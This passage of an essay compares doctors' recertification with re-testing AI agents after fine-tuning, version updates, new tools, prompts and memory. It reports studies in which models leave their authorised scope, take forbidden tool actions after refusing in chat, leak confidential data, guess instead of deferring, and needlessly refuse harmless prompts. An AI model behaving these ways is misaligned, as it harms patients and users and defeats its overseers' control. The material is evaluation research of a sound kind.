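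Many specialists object to being tested on work they no longer do. A cardiologist who only implants pacemakers may see little point in a question about heart valves. The usual reply is that her certificate covers the whole discipline and she could take up the rest of it tomorrow. This is a fair defence of the certificate, but it also means that her score depends partly on questions about patients she doesn't treat. A hospital deciding whether she may implant pacemakers unsupervised would learn more from the results of her pacemaker implants.

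### Coming back after an absence in Australia

Australian regulators set recency-of-practice standards, which define how much recent work a health professional needs to stay registered. Main and Anderson explain that the standards should ensure enough recent practice in the scope in which the person intends to work. Someone who is still working can therefore fall short by practising very little or by moving to a different field.

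The standard that the Medical Board of Australia introduced in 2016 requires doctors to practise for the equivalent of four full-time weeks in one year or twelve over three years. The requirements for a doctor who falls short depend on how long she has been away and how experienced she was when she stopped.

| Experience before the absence | Time away | What the doctor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | Up to 1 year | Nothing extra |
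| Two years or more | 1 to 3 years | Complete a year's worth of relevant professional development before returning |
| Two years or more | More than 3 years | Have the Board approve a plan for professional development and re-entry |
| Less than two years | More than 1 year | Start in a supervised training position that the Board has approved |

A doctor who moves into a substantially different field also needs a plan, even if she has never been away.

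The distinction by experience fits the research on fading skills, in which experienced surgeons kept more of what they had learned than novices. The cut-offs have weaker support, since Main and Anderson's review and two earlier ones for the Australian regulator, in 2012 and 2015, found no agreement on when to assess a returning practitioner. A year's worth of courses is also an odd remedy for two years away from operating, since it may restore knowledge but not dexterity or judgement.

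Testing people during an absence may not be enough either. Main and Anderson describe a study of 27 surgical residents, some of whom took repeated tests of basic skills during their research years. Those who took the tests made fewer errors in following the rules of a procedure than those who didn't, but just as many in choosing how to approach it.

Rules also work only if doctors know about them. Two-thirds of the British eye surgeons surveyed about the pandemic pause in cataract operations did not know of any guidelines on returning to practice. The pause lasted eight months, which would not have triggered any extra step for an experienced doctor in Australia.

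### What renewal can show about asking for help

A knowledge question can show whether a doctor knows when a patient needs a surgeon, but not whether she would call the surgeon at three in the morning. ABIM lets doctors look things up while they answer, as they would at work, but forbids them to consult another person. Although this rule is sensible for a test of one doctor's knowledge, it means the test never records whether she asks for help when she needs it, which a supervisor at home relies on her to do.

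The American Board of Anesthesiology has asked doctors to rate how confident they are in their MOCA Minute answers. The ratings don't count towards the result, and the board has used them mainly as feedback to help doctors decide what to study.

Such ratings could also distinguish between doctors with the same score. Suppose two anaesthetists each answer 120 questions in a year and get 24 wrong. One had marked herself as unsure on 20 of those 24, the other on only 6, so the first was confidently wrong 4 times and the second 18 times. If they behave on the ward as they do on the test, the second is more worrying, because she will more often feel sure when she is wrong and so won't ask for help. The board would also have to count how often each was unsure of a right answer, or a doctor could look cautious by marking every answer as a guess.

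Even then, confidence ratings would measure only whether doctors recognize their limits. Doctors who do might still not ask for help, since admitting doubt to a computer is much easier than calling a senior colleague.

Colleague feedback in the UK scheme is better suited to detecting deference, since nurses and other doctors see who asks for help. The GMC also requires the doctor to reflect on how her own assessment compares with theirs. If she thinks she consults readily and the ward sister disagrees, the appraiser can ask about that specific disagreement. But the survey may happen only once in five years, the doctor chooses who takes part, and a general questionnaire may miss one dangerous night when she didn't call for help.

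Colleague feedback also works worst for doctors who move around. UMbRELLA interviewed a locum GP, a doctor who fills temporary gaps. Some of his colleagues had declined to give feedback because they didn't know enough about his work, which left him with what he called "a rather skewed group" of respondents. Yet his frequent moves were a reason to want good evidence about how he behaved among strangers.

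The annual appraisal could also reveal deference, if a doctor talked openly about a time when she should have asked for help. She is less likely to do so if she thinks her words could be used against her. In 2018 a survey by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, found that over half of GPs had stopped or changed their written reflections after the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor who had been struck off. One appraiser told UMbRELLA that they deliberately left out the required warning about reporting concerns to the GMC, because people who hear it "will not say what they would like to say".

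Supervisors' ratings aren't obviously a better guide. Gray and colleagues (2024) studied almost 6,900 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on ABIM's initial certification examination were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The doctors' end-of-training ratings from their residency programmes showed no such link. These ratings covered professionalism and communication as well as knowledge, but deaths are a crude measure of whether a doctor asks for help, so the result doesn't show that supervisors misjudged which doctors would do so.

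### Renewal by calendar and renewal after a change

UK revalidation and US continuing certification both run on fixed schedules. When a British doctor changes employer, the GMC keeps her revalidation date, and her new responsible officer must make a recommendation by then. Suppose a GP revalidates in March and takes a job in an emergency department in April. She isn't due to revalidate again for almost five years, although most of the evidence behind her licence comes from general practice.

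If doctors change jobs at random points in the cycle, they wait two and a half years on average for their next recommendation. The annual appraisal, which must cover their new work, shortens the average wait for any review to about six months. Doctors must also tell the GMC straight away if their designated body, the organisation responsible for their revalidation, changes. The GMC says the new responsible officer may ask for a doctor's recent appraisals or receive information from the previous officer. But Archer and colleagues found that organisations didn't reliably share information when doctors moved. They also warned that tighter oversight in large hospitals could encourage some doctors to move to places with less oversight.

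Some renewals instead follow a change in a doctor's work, such as Australia's plan for doctors entering a different field or an American hospital's evaluation of a newly privileged doctor. These reviews happen when the old evidence is most likely to have stopped applying, and they can cover only what is new. For the GP in the emergency department, a review might cover major injuries, very sick children and whom to call about each, without reassessing her record with chest infections.

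The weakness of this approach is that it depends on somebody noticing the change. A surgeon who stays in one post for twenty years may gradually lose dexterity, fall behind on new treatments or take on harder cases without signing a new contract. If the rules make every declared change burdensome, doctors also have a reason to describe a new kind of work as an extension of the old.

Revalidation on a fixed date works for the surgeon who never changes jobs, provided that it requires evidence about her operating. If she could renew her licence with five years of course certificates and a satisfactory patient survey, her hospital would learn nothing about how well she operates. The GP would benefit more from a review in her first weeks, with some of it at night, when she has to decide whether to wake someone.

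## Fine-tuning and new model versions

Unlike a doctor who changes jobs, a model whose weights have changed is no longer the one the old evidence describes, even if it keeps its name, tools and work. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its prescription agent on 5,000 past renewals that pharmacists approved, to teach it the hospital's way of writing dosage instructions. The hospital does not intend to change when the agent refers a request to a pharmacist, but none of the examples contains a referral, so the agent may refer fewer requests afterwards.

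### Why training on one thing changes another

During training, a language model learns to defer, and it uses many of the same weights for this as for grammar and pharmacology. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the desired output more likely. An adjustment that makes "renew for 28 days" more likely for one kind of request can also make it more likely for others, including some that the old version would have referred. Fine-tuning doesn't correct this unless the training data include such cases.

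Training by reward can discourage deference more directly. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, use a simple rule for mathematics problems. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer to a solvable problem, 1 point for "I don't know" in reply to an unsolvable one, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the chance that a problem is unsolvable, and p the chance that the model gets it right if it is solvable. The average rewards are then

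Answering: (1 − q) × p

"I don't know": q

Ordinary training sets contain only solvable problems, so "I don't know" never earns a reward. Even a wild guess earns more on average, because it is occasionally right. A reward intended to improve the model's mathematics therefore also encourages guessing.

### Harmless training and lost refusals

Most experiments on this subject measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as writing a death threat. Refusing differs from deferring, since a model may refuse to write a threat that it is able to write. But developers usually add both behaviours late in training, so a change in refusals is a reason to check whether deference has changed too.

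In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on general-purpose instructions that contained nothing harmful. Both models' answers became more harmful on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much such results depend on chance in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Then they sent each model 440 harmful requests and used another model to judge whether the responses complied. Compliance rose substantially in every case.

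The size of the rise was much less consistent. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests. Even a single fine-tuned model could refuse a request to insult foreign students on one attempt and comply on the next. A hospital that fine-tunes its agent twice with the same recipe therefore needs to test both versions and run each test several times.

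Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the new content or the training process itself caused the damage. They had Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Compliance with harmful requests had risen only slightly by the end of training, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it had fallen. New content therefore seems to cause most of the damage.

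GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, but outsiders can't see what the company does. The study's other models were small, and all the requests were in English and came from one benchmark, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or other kinds of request.

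Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals are easy to lose because models learn them as stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful instructions began with the words "I cannot provide information". In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, in roughly 100 steps. They argue that a phrase with so little connection to the request is easy to learn and overwrite. If the model instead explains what is wrong with a particular request, it draws on abilities it uses all the time, so later training should disturb the behaviour less.

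They tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Each model was first trained on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. Some versions learned to answer the harmful ones with stock refusals, and others learned to explain the harm. All versions were then trained on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful test prompts that got a harmful reply before and after this further training.

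| Model | Stock refusals: before | Stock refusals: after | Explanations: before | Explanations: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The versions trained on explanations were safer at both points, but the evidence that their training lasted longer is mixed. On Llama, harmful replies rose by 26 percentage points with explanations and 38 with stock refusals. The increases were almost the same on Mistral, and on Qwen the increase was larger with explanations. Most of the advantage on Qwen and Mistral was present from the start.

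Every version gave harmful replies to more than half of the prompts by the end. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained another version of Mistral-7B on pairs of better and worse answers. It then gave almost no harmful replies (0.06%), but after further training on harmless instructions the figure rose to 75.4%. Test results from before the further training, however strong, would not have applied to the model afterward.

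The prescription agent's referrals may also be stock phrases, such as "This request needs a pharmacist". If referrals behave like refusals, the hospital might do better to train the agent to explain why each request needs a pharmacist. Zhang and colleagues studied only harmful requests, so this is a guess.

### Answering when the right reply is "I don't know"

Experiments on abstention come closer to deference. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled *AbstentionBench*, 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. In one example, a model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but isn't told the dog's weight. It could pass by asking for the weight, pointing out that the weight was missing or saying it didn't know.

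Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, with the models from which developers had fine-tuned them. One pair had 32 billion weights and the other 70 billion. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They did worse even on unanswerable questions in mathematics and science, where this kind of training raises accuracy. When the researchers let the smaller reasoning model write more before answering, its accuracy improved, but it didn't abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often.

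The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models can internally recognise when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. A supervisor faces a similar problem with a resident who realises she is lost but doesn't phone the attending. A test of an AI agent should therefore score what it finally does, because a pharmacist acting on its output wouldn't see the doubt in its working notes.

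Tülu 3's developers published copies of the model from successive stages of training, so researchers could see where abstention was lost. Training on example answers, and then on people's preferences between answers, mostly improved abstention, but during the first of these stages it dropped sharply on questions with a detail missing from the background information. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced abstention again. An update can therefore make an agent better at recognising a false assumption and worse at noticing that the kidney test result is missing. To see this, the hospital would need separate results for each kind of doubtful request.

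The scores contain some error because a small model decided whether each answer counted as an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the newest models abstain. Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version still gives evidence of what the fine-tuning did.

Shi and colleagues found a more extreme effect when they applied reinforcement fine-tuning themselves, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on three sets of unanswerable questions, and with every question they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. After the usual training, "I don't know" made up 2% of replies or less in 9 of the 12 tests, and the highest figure was 16%.

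Teaching a model new facts can have the same effect. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion weights, that had properly abstained when asked about things they couldn't know. They trained both on sets of new facts, some invented and some from recent news, until the models could reproduce almost all of them. When asked about matters outside both their old and new knowledge after standard fine-tuning, the models acknowledged their ignorance in 0 to 15% of cases, as assessed by human judges. For example, one model had originally replied that it knew nothing of a death that Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, which was Pope Francis's. After training on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy" or "Ringo Starr's", depending on the fine-tuning method.

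*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) offers an explanation. When a training example contains a fact the model has rarely or never seen, training forces it to produce an answer it has no basis for, and it then tends to do the same with other questions it can't answer. Shen and colleagues also looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. Before training, the activations for questions it could answer were clearly separate from those for questions it couldn't, but afterwards the two groups overlapped. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the overlap caused the false answers.

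The hospital could easily make this mistake by fine-tuning its agent on the new edition of its drug list. The agent might learn every entry but then invent a dose for a drug that isn't on the list, and a test that covered only the listed drugs would miss the error.

### Agents trained to finish the job

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on records of agents completing harmless tasks on websites or in code. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested the models on ordinary tasks and harmful ones, such as sharing files illegally. The table shows the results for three models on web tasks and two on code tasks.

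| Model and work | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

After fine-tuning, all five models were better at ordinary work and carried out more harmful tasks. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to a loss of safety, but the Qwen result suggests that greater skill also contributed. Qwen carried out four times as many harmful tasks as before, even though it also refused more. Before fine-tuning, it had neither refused nor completed about 83% of them, so it had probably tried many and failed. The percentages suggest that the web test had only 63 harmful tasks,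 so Qwen's refusals would have risen from 2 to 8 and GLM's from 2 to 3. Changes that small are hard to interpret, but the rise in harmful tasks carried out was large.

An agent's early safety record may therefore reflect incompetence. If the prescription agent has never altered a patient's allergy record, it may be staying within its permissions, or it may not have worked out how to open the record. In the second case, training that makes the agent better with the software would remove a safeguard that the hospital didn't know it was relying on.

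*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related experiment on a larger model, with a test closer to staying within authorised scope. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use, then tested it in scenarios where it could leak confidential information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. Training on harmless records raised this to 15.5%, and training on records of misbehaviour raised it to about 24%, whether or not the researchers had first filtered out the harmful actions. The damage was narrow, as none of the models schemed or faked compliance in other tests, so a hospital that had run only those other tests would have concluded that nothing had changed.

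None of these studies measures whether an agent asks for help when a legitimate task becomes too difficult. An agent that refuses every harmful task can still guess at a drug dose instead of asking for help.

### Keeping deference through an update

One remedy is to include cases that call for deference in the new training. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of their mathematics problems with unsolvable versions, the three larger models answered "I don't know" to between 79% and 85% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems, up from 8% or less. The effect carried over to unanswerable factual questions. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by five percentage points or less on four test sets, and by up to ten on the fifth, which had only 40 problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, answered "I don't know" to only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, barely more than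 before.

Their reward rule still encourages a model to guess when a problem is solvable but too hard for it, because the rule rewards "I don't know" only when a problem has no answer. Suppose a problem has a 2% chance of being unsolvable and the model has a 10% chance of solving it otherwise. Guessing earns 0.098 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0.02. A resident trained this way would notice a missing test result but wouldn't call for help with a complete case that was beyond her.

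*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a remedy that depends on identifying which training examples contain facts new to the model. The researchers replaced the answers in those examples with "I don't know". Without this change, accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training continued. With it, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%, while the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%.

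Shen and colleagues preserve the old behaviour without adding such examples. Their method freezes most of the weights (80% worked best), replaces the names in the training examples with invented ones, and trains the updated model to respond to these altered examples as the old version would. Human judges found that the models acknowledged their ignorance in at least 95% of cases. The models also still recalled 99% of well-known facts correctly, so they weren't simply declining more questions of every kind. The researchers haven't shown that the method works on larger models or on decisions to refer a case.

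Training a model specifically to abstain can also lower its overall performance. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models may use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge, tested three models of 3 to 7 billion weights that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. All three abstained correctly more often, but they also attempted fewer questions that they could have answered. One of them, Abstain-R1, scored 44.9% overall, below the 49.1% of the model it was made from. The tests may partly explain why these results differ from those of Shi and colleagues. Abstain-R1 had trained without retrieved documents, and the other two had learned to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, even when they could have answered without them. Abstention training that suits one kind of work may cause needless deference in another.

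A more ambitious approach is to prove before an update that it can't break a stated limit. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, point out that without such a guarantee, even a harmless update calls for a complete new evaluation before safety-critical use, which is often too expensive. Their method looks for a region T around the current weights in which every possible setting of the weights, θ′, satisfies

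E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here x is a case, y is the correct response, φ is a penalty for the model's behaviour on that case, E is the average over cases and δ is the highest average penalty allowed. The developer can then train on anything. If the new weights fall outside T, the method moves them to the nearest point inside it.

For the prescription agent, φ could be 1 whenever the agent handles a request that it should have referred, and 0 otherwise. With δ at 0.02, any update within T would keep such errors to at most 2% of requests. Because the developer estimates the average from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability and only for requests like those in the sample, so it wouldn't cover the children's clinic. A region that is too small would also stop the agent from learning anything useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech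 detection and adaptation to new languages, but nobody has yet used it to protect an agent's referrals.

### From one release to the next

A hospital that rents its model can't freeze weights or choose training examples. When the provider releases a new version, the hospital usually knows little about how the training differed, so it has to compare what the two versions do.

Abstention can rise or fall between model versions. In the OpenAI figures given earlier, it fell from o1 to o3 but rose from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini declined to answer about 1 in 76 of the questions it didn't get right, and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 2 in 3. A hospital therefore can't tell from a model's newer release date whether it defers more or less.

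Medical disclaimers have changed more consistently. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested successive generations of models on medical questions and images, and counted the answers that included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The share with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

A disclaimer is a weak proxy for deference. A model can attach the same warning to a correct answer and a dangerous one, and the warning doesn't refer the case to anyone. A warning on every answer doesn't help the reader pick out the doubtful ones. A model without disclaimers might also defer well, for example by asking about kidney disease before it suggests a dose. The decline in disclaimers still shows that a cautious habit can almost disappear over a few generations of models. Anyone who relied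 on those warnings to send patients to a doctor would have needed to check every new version.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, acting as an agent, left its authorised scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater capability may explain part of the rise, since a weaker model may attempt the same thing and fail, as Qwen seems to have done with harmful web tasks. Evaluators would have to count attempts as well as successes to tell whether the newer model tries more often or just succeeds more often. A hospital would have reason to worry either way, because an agent that succeeds where it used to fail needs better judgement about when to stop.

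There is also evidence of stability across model versions. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models with publicly available weights and up to 72 billion parameters, measuring how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Both rates varied less between generations of the same family than between families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while compliance with harmful prompts stayed below 0.12%. Successive Qwen models all refused few harmless prompts.

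With so few generations in each family, the differences between families weren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and p = 0.14 for complying with harmful ones). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that, among the generations they tested, one version is reasonably representative of its family, but they don't extend this conclusion to future generations. Their prompts mostly concerned hateful or sensitive subjects, so the audit doesn't show whether models within a family are equally good at recognising gaps in their knowledge or staying within their permissions. Even the small change in Llama was an increase of about 30% in refusals of harmless prompts, and pharmacists would notice if the prescription agent's needless referrals rose by the same proportion.

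The audit and the fine-tuning experiments are compatible. A developer that gives each generation similar safety training may get similar behaviour each time, whereas a customer who fine-tunes a finished model usually doesn't repeat that training. For example, in the audit, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 0.16% of harmful prompts on a benchmark called OR-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1-7B, which DeepSeek made by retraining a related Qwen model to reason, complied with 29.71%. Its Qwen origins would have been a poor guide to its behaviour, and the same could be true of the hospital's own fine-tuned agent.

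### More accurate, but wrong in new places

An update can also weaken evidence about the people who work with a model. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues observed that people who receive advice from an AI system gradually learn when it tends to be wrong and overrule it in those cases. An update that makes the system more accurate but changes which cases it gets wrong makes this knowledge unreliable. In experiments with online workers, such updates could make the person and the system perform worse together.

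They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the earlier example, the old agent would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 requests and its successor on 60. Suppose the successor corrects 70 of the old errors and makes 30 new ones. It then gets right 870 of the 900 requests that the old agent got right, so its compatibility is 870/900, or about 97%.

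Those 30 new errors may do more harm than 30 familiar ones, because staff haven't learned to check for them. Suppose a pharmacist knows that the old agent sometimes confused two strengths of liquid paracetamol, so she checks every such renewal, even those the agent hasn't referred. The new agent never confuses the two strengths, but it overlooks interactions with blood thinners, which the old agent always caught. She keeps checking the paracetamol renewals and misses the interactions.

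Bansal and colleagues also showed that retraining on more data could introduce new errors in models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Developers could reduce these errors by penalising them during training, though this sometimes made the model less accurate overall. A hospital that rents its model can't change the training, but before switching it can run both versions on the same requests and show its pharmacists the requests that only the new version gets wrong.

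## New prompts, tools and sites around an unchanged model

A hospital can keep the same model snapshot and still change how often its agent defers, because the scaffold around the model determines what the model reads, what happens to its reply and whether it gets another turn. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the name "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that an agent will behave as its bare model's answers suggest, and argues that this assumption can fail because the agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs, interacts with its surroundings and processes information differently.

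A change to the scaffold can affect how often the agent meets a case it should hand over, whether it can do so, and how much harm follows if it doesn't. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional safety arguments rely on well-specified system boundaries, whereas an AI system's risks change with its scaffold and where people use it.

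### From answering a question to placing an order

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists use a language model to answer dosing questions. In a test, 100 questions leave out something essential, such as the patient's weight, and the model points out the gap in 92. The hospital then connects the same version of the model to its ordering system, through a tool that submits an order once it has a drug, a dose and a frequency. A doctor asks the model to start a patient on a blood thinner, but nobody has recorded the patient's weight.

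In the chat window, the model could reply that it needed the weight, and the pharmacist would read the reply. Now the reply goes to a program that accepts only orders. If the program discards anything else and ends the task, nobody learns that the weight is missing and the patient goes without the drug. If it returns an error message and lets the model try again, the model may eventually fill in a plausible dose. The 92% describes only a first reply in a chat. If the model had an independent 8% chance of guessing on each of up to five tries, it would submit a guess in about 34% of such cases (1 − 0.92⁵). Real tries aren't independent. The figure would be lower if the model always guessed on the same few cases, and higher if each error message made it more likely to guess.

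A wrong answer is also more dangerous now, because an order may go straight to the dispensary, whereas a pharmacist used to read each answer before anyone acted on it. The hospital could add a second tool that sends questions to the pharmacist on call, but it would then have to test whether the model uses that tool. For each test request, the hospital should record whether the agent placed a correct order, placed a wrong one, asked a question that reached a person, or did nothing.

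Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also avoid harmful actions when given tools. They sent five models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as chat messages and then with tools available, such as tools for retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, including going ahead without a required approval. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools, they took a forbidden action on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B did worst. It refused about 290 of 384 requests in chat, then made a forbidden call on about 150 of those.

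Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it seldom used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and every call on a harmful request broke a rule. A hospital that judged the model by its few forbidden actions would mistake infrequent tool use for good judgement.

The chat and tool versions of a request had the same intent, but the tool versions named particular tools, so wording may explain part of the gap. The requests were also harmful rather than too difficult, and the largest model had 70 billion weights. Model size is probably not the whole explanation, because *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) notes that Cartagena and Teixeira had already found a similar mismatch in the most advanced models of their time.

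*Before Retrieval Begins* also describes models that start a document search and then decline the request in words. An evaluator who read only the final message would count this as a refusal. In the ordering example, the system could send the order and then display a sensible sentence about the missing weight.

Simply having a tool available may cause part of the change. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change appeared before anyone had told the model to act. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but the point at which they refused had moved. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of their five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the forbidden calls, mostly by stopping the model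 from using a tool rather than leading it to a safer call. If decisions to ask for missing information behave the same way, the hospital should repeat its deference test after adding a tool, even one it expects the agent to use rarely.

### Instructions, documents and memories

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives with each request. Adding a rule that every opioid request needs a pharmacist creates occasions to defer that the old test didn't include. Adding a sentence such as "Pharmacists are busy, so complete requests where possible" doesn't change the requests or the means of referral, but it may make the agent refer less often.

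Gupta and colleagues compared three system prompts: one neutral, one with explicit safety reminders and one that encouraged efficient tool use. The table shows what share of the requests that the model refused in chat led to a forbidden action when it had tools.

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminders | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
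| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |

Safety reminders lowered the share in every model, though the two-point drop in Mistral could easily be due to chance, since each figure is based on at most 128 requests. Encouragement to use tools roughly doubled the share in Mistral and Command R but lowered it in the other three. A hospital therefore can't predict what a new sentence in the prompt will do from its wording or from its effect on another model.

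Retrieved documents mainly change when the agent should defer. Once it can look up the hospital's drug list, it should answer some questions that it was previously right to decline. It also has new reasons to defer, because a document may be out of date, concern a different strength of the drug or contradict another document. To test this, the hospital could ask each question three times, once with a document that contains the answer, once with a similar document that doesn't, and once with no document. The second version matters most, because a missing dose can be easy to overlook on a page about the right drug. However, an agent could also pass that version through needless deference, by declining whenever the documents lack the answer, as two of the models in *DeclineCraft* did.

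An agent's memory is a store of notes that it writes while working and rereads later. Suppose a pharmacist approves an early renewal for a patient going abroad, and the agent notes that early renewals are acceptable for travel. A month later, it renews a sedative early for someone else without asking. The prompt and weights are unchanged, but the agent no longer behaves as it did in the test. An agent with memory can learn from a supervisor's correction, unlike the AI systems that Patil and colleagues described, but it can also learn the wrong lesson.

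*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that accumulated experience can weaken safety even when it is benign. The hospital can check its agent by running the same requests with an empty memory and with the current one. Any difference larger than the usual variation between runs would come from the notes in memory.

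### Approval, step limits and someone to ask

Permission settings determine which actions the agent may take without approval. They don't change which cases need a human, but they affect how much harm a missed referral can do. Suppose the agent sends 20 wrong orders in 1,000 for approval and pharmacists stop 18 of them, so 2 reach patients. That record of 2 errors in 1,000 reflects the work of both the agent and the pharmacists. If the hospital removes the approval step, all 20 wrong orders reach patients, even though the agent's skill and deference haven't changed.

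People do loosen these settings as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which draws on millions of interactions, includes data on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to CFA UK's summary, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it, like an attending who no longer stands beside the resident but still watches and steps in. A hospital that adopted the same setting without that supervision would have much less protection.

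A longer task gives the agent more chances to miss a question it should ask. Suppose it should ask at one step in 50 and does so three-quarters of the time. Its chance of missing a question is then 0.5% per step. If steps are independent, it misses at least one in about 5% of ten-step tasks and 39% of hundred-step tasks. A test on short tasks would therefore underestimate how often this happens in long ones. A strict step limit can also do harm if the agent uses its last step before asking.

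Asking for clarification also requires someone to answer. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary of Anthropic's data by the software company Cosmic. According to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews, the sample was 500,000 interactive sessions, and Claude Code's stops increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did.

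These figures show that an agent can ask questions often when a person is at the keyboard. They don't show whether it asked at the right moments, because nobody had marked in advance which turns needed a question. They also don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, since the tasks and users varied too. Asking is also easiest in interactive sessions, whereas an agent that runs overnight may have to wait until morning, abandon the task or guess.

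Human oversight may also be less common on harder work. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people oversaw 87% of tool calls for simple tasks but 67% for complex ones, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Claude Code sessions suggest that agents need to ask more often on complex tasks, but a person may be there to answer less often.

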